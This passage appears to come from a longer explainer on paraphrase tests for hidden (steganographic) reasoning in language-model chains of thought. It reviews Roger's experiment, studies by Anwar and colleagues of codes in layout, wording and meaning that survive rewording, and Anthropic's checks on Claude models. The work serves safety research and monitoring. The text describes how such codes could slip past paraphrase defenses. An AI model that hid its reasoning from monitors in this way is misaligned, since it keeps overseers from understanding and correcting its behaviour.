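Deleting words should break a fragile code. If the original chains had relied on such a code and the rewording had removed it, the deletions should have done more harm to the original chains than to the reworded ones. Roger found no significant difference, but he considers this evidence ambiguous because badly damaged text is hard for a model to imitate for reasons unrelated to codes.

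The results with empty chains and with counting show that accuracy depended mostly on the written reasoning. The reasoning raised accuracy by more than 50 points, and extra positions without content could not replace it.

### A rough bound on the hidden part

Near-equal scores would mean little if the rewording had missed most of the code. Roger dealt with this by estimating how much it must have caught. From the visible changes in style, he thought it very unlikely that the rewording had broken less than 20% of the link between wording and later reasoning. If accuracy falls in proportion to the share of the link that breaks, the full contribution of the wording is at most five times the observed gap:

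hidden contribution ≤ gap / share broken

Roger put five times the gap at about 7 points, which implies a gap of about 1.4 points. Reasoning adds over 50 points, so wording could account for no more than about a seventh of the benefit. He added that a gap of 5 points in a future model would worry him a great deal, since five times that is 25 points, or half the gain.

The assumption of proportionality is the weak part. In the earlier example, a model stores "odd" or "even" in its wording. If a broken link forces the later step to guess at random, breaking 20% of the links makes 10% of the readings wrong. The effect on the final value depends on how the code works, as the table shows. The last column gives the most that the wording could contribute if the gap is 1.4 points.

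| Hidden working | Final value correct | Share of the benefit lost | Most the wording could add (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value, stored once | 90% | 20% | 7 |
| One value, stored three times | 97% | 6% | 25 |
| Ten rounds, each value stored once | 55% | 89% | 1.6 |
| Ten rounds, each value stored three times | 78% | 44% | 3.2 |

The bound is too low for a single result that the model repeats, because the result can survive in one copy even if rewording destroys the others. It is too high for a long hidden calculation, which is the kind a model would need a code for, because errors in a few steps make all the later steps wrong.

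Chance also adds some uncertainty. Roger gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1 point. If the two errors were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.4 points, or 7 after multiplying by five. He used the same problems for both copies, which makes the real error smaller, but the bound is still only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Roger also pointed out that a little visible reasoning may produce most of the 50 points, in which case hidden reasoning could be a larger part of the model's thinking than its share of the points suggests.

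### Can a code survive the rewording?

A commenter on Roger's results asked how one can tell whether a model uses no code or the rewording left the code in place. If the rewording model turned every numbered list into a bulleted one and vice versa, the code would still be there, and a new model could learn the swapped version. The code disappears only if the rewording always uses one kind of list or picks at random. Roger hoped that his common style and random sampling had removed any code, but agreed that he couldn't say how completely.

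Anwar and colleagues trained models to hide one fact about the applicant in summaries of loan applications, and to read the fact back from the summary and use it to predict the decision. They used six simple codes, two in the layout of the text, two in the choice of words or sentence structure, and two in the meaning. They then had a model reword the summaries, either lightly, with instructions adapted from Roger's, or thoroughly, with instructions to disrupt every possible code. The table shows how often the model reading the summary still predicted the right decision.

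| Where the code lay | Original | Light rewording | Thorough rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Words or sentence structure | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

Light rewording destroyed only one of the six codes. Assuming that a broken signal leaves the reader guessing between two options, light rewording broke 0%, 8%, 32% and 100% of the link for the four codes in layout and wording. Two of these figures are below the 20% that Roger took as a safe minimum. The multiplier would be about 12 instead of 5 for the code at 8%, and there would be no bound for the code at 0%.

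Codes in the meaning survived both versions almost intact, as Roger had expected. Anwar and colleagues argue that the test aims to keep the meaning and remove any code, but can't do both when the code is in the meaning.

These results may overstate the problem for Roger's experiment. Anwar and colleagues trained their models on clear examples of each code, and they acknowledge that a code that develops during reinforcement learning may be messier and easier to break. A model also has more choice about what to mention in a loan summary than in a maths solution, though even in maths the method it tries first can carry a signal.

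Another commenter objected that Claude 3.5 Sonnet might have learned the same code as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and preserved it while rewording. Roger said this would surprise him very much, but that he would like to see the test with other rewording models. He had tried the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, but it was very hard to get it to reword long texts.

### Can rewording damage real content?

A drop in accuracy can also mislead, because the rewrite might have lost part of the argument. In a sample of the loan summaries, thorough rewording damaged important content in 16% of cases, compared with 3% for light rewording. One rewrite turned annual expenses of $18,742 into monthly ones, and another turned 12 years into "a decade and a half".

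Anwar and colleagues also reworded 2,000 summaries that contained no hidden code. Thorough rewording lowered decision accuracy by only 3 points overall, but accuracy on applications that deserved rejection fell from 67% to 59%. The rewording had made the text vaguer and left out some of the high expenses and other bad signs. A researcher who saw such a drop in a paraphrase test could wrongly conclude that the rewording had destroyed a hidden code.

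Anwar and colleagues conclude that neither result of the test is easy to interpret. In Roger's experiment, though, any damage to the content would lower the score of the model trained on reworded text and so widen the gap. He found hardly any gap, so such damage cannot have been hiding a code. An unfamiliar style could also widen the gap by making the text harder to imitate, which is why Roger told the rewording model to use common formatting. If the plainer style made the text easier to imitate, it could have offset a small drop in the score, and the experiment doesn't rule this out.

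Their measure, the steganographic gap, was positive for all six codes. It fell sharply when rewording removed a code but not when the code survived, so researchers could use it to check whether a rewrite has removed a code.

### Can the new model learn the code?

Roger's method works only if the base model can learn from 10,000 examples whatever Claude 3.7 Sonnet learned through long reinforcement learning. Anwar and colleagues object that the base model might fail to learn a code hidden in the wording. Both copies of the base model would then score the same, even if the model that wrote the chains used the code.

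Schulz and colleagues found that steganographic reasoning is harder to learn than hidden messages or open ciphers, which gives this objection some weight. A copy could learn to imitate the style of the coded text without learning to use it for computation. Imitation has one advantage over reinforcement learning here, because every example includes both the coded wording and the step that depends on it. But the training doesn't identify which word choices matter.

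Even so, the copy trained on reworded text scored about as well as the other, which shows that the readable content was enough to teach a model to solve these problems at that level. A new model could do without any code in the original chains. Roger notes that such a code might still have mattered by helping the original model discover good methods during its training. The reworded chains would then pass on those methods without the code.

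One could also compare both copies with the model that wrote the chains. If that model scored much higher than either copy, the copies would have missed something. This might not be a code, because 10,000 examples may be too few to teach the copies everything that model learned from reinforcement learning.

### Rewording while the model writes

A commenter on Roger's experiment preferred a more direct test with no retraining. The original model would write a paragraph, another model would reword it, and the original would continue from the reworded version. If the original model still reached the right answers, it must have been relying on the meaning of its text.

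Roger had already tried something like this and found that it distracts the model. Just asking the model to divide its thoughts into marked blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7 points. That is as large as his upper bound on the hidden contribution, so a fall of this size under live rewording would not show that the original wording hid useful computation. The distraction could also grow as the text gets longer, because the model's next paragraph picks up some of the reworded style, the other model rewords it again, and the text drifts away from anything the model would have written.

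Roger suggested getting the model used to the interruptions. Experimenters would cut existing chains into blocks, reword a random number of the opening blocks, and train a model on the mixture before rewording its text as it writes. A simpler control would train a model on text in blocks without rewording any of it, to remove the harm caused by the blocks alone. The first design shares a weakness with the original experiment, because the model could learn a reworded version of the code during the extra training.

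The chat model that Lanham and colleagues tested continued from reworded text without losing accuracy. But it had only a few sentences to write, and the researchers reworded its text only once.

### Does maths give a model any reason to hide its working?

Several readers questioned the use of maths problems. They argued that a model solving them has no reason to develop a code if nothing penalizes long reasoning, so finding no code is weak evidence about models under more pressure. Roger replied that maths was one of the few subjects where written reasoning helps a great deal, and that companies do large amounts of reinforcement learning on it. He thinks his results mostly rule out some people's expectation that there would be plenty of hidden reasoning even under mild length limits, because English is an inefficient way to write down calculations.

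The experiment used only chains generated under a fairly generous length limit, so Roger agreed that it would be worth repeating with tighter limits. He also agreed that a model whose developers had penalized the content of its reasoning would be more interesting to study than one doing maths.

### Checks on newer models

Anthropic repeated Roger's test on Claude Opus 4.6 and published the result in February 2026 in the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks released alongside it. The test used 11,000 chains of thought on maths problems from the model's reinforcement learning. Claude Sonnet 4 reworded them, following new instructions that made it copy long stretches of the original less often. This partly answers the objection that light rewording leaves codes intact.

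Anthropic compared the two trained copies on AIME 2025, a US competition for strong school mathematicians, with 16 attempts at each question. Their scores were very similar, and Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information that Opus 4.6 uses in its reasoning on maths tasks. The competition had 30 questions across two exams, so each copy made at most 480 attempts, about a third as many as in Roger's test. A gap of a few points could easily be due to chance, so a fivefold bound would also be loose.

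Because the test was expensive, Anthropic ran it on a version of Opus 4.6 from before the end of training. Most of the reinforcement learning was complete by then, and Anthropic expects that a code would develop gradually if it developed at all. Anthropic had also tried to keep the content of the reasoning from influencing the reward, though a technical error broke this rule in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. So Opus 4.6, like the model in Roger's test, had little to gain from disguising its reasoning when it solved the maths problems.

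Before reinforcement learning, Opus 4.6 learned from reasoning by earlier Claude models, mostly Opus 4.5. If one of those models had developed a code, Opus 4.6 could have picked it up, as Gwern feared. The rewording would have removed that code, as it would a new one, unless Sonnet 4 shared it.

In a paper revised in April 2026, Anwar and colleagues wrote that no leading developer other than Anthropic had publicly reported a test to rule out encoded reasoning. Anthropic has not made such a test a regular part of its reports. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, has no section on encoded reasoning.

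Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling their chain of thought, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI had earlier found that models struggle with such control, which was a reason to doubt that they could adopt a code on purpose. That reason is now weaker for the newest models. Still, controlling what the reasoning mentions is much simpler than storing results in the wording and computing with them.

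### Is strange wording useful to the model?

Anthropic says that Opus 4.6 reasons in the same ordinary language it uses in its answers. Some other models do not. Anwar and colleagues quote an odd passage from o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning. They cite two 2025 studies, by Schoen and colleagues and by Jose, that found non-standard language in the chains of thought of leading reasoning models. They also cite an explanation that such text is a harmless by-product of training.

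A model can use strange vocabulary if training teaches it to. In Anwar and colleagues' coin-flip task, for example, a model reasoned with unrelated words that stood for heads and tails.

They then trained a small model to reword this text so that a reader who didn't know the words could use it too, without changing the first model's answers. This nearly eliminated the difference between the two readers, while a rewording model trained without that aim did not. The rewording had translated the code into plain language instead of deleting it. In a paraphrase test, such a translation would leave accuracy unchanged, so useful jargon would look like decoration.

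Nobody knows in advance what, if anything, o3's strange words mean. A rewording model that can't interpret a strange word can copy it, drop it or guess at its meaning. If it copies the word, the test can't detect any use the word has. If it drops the word and accuracy falls, the word may have carried a result, or the gap in the sentence may have disrupted the model's reasoning. Removing 5% of words at random lowered accuracy slightly in Roger's experiment, so gaps alone could cause a drop. A fair test would compare deleting the strange words with deleting the same number of ordinary ones.

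Even if the strange words matter, they might only be shorthand that a reader could learn, as the reader puzzled by "depurate" partly did. The paraphrase tests on Claude models do not help decide this, because the original reasoning already read like ordinary English.
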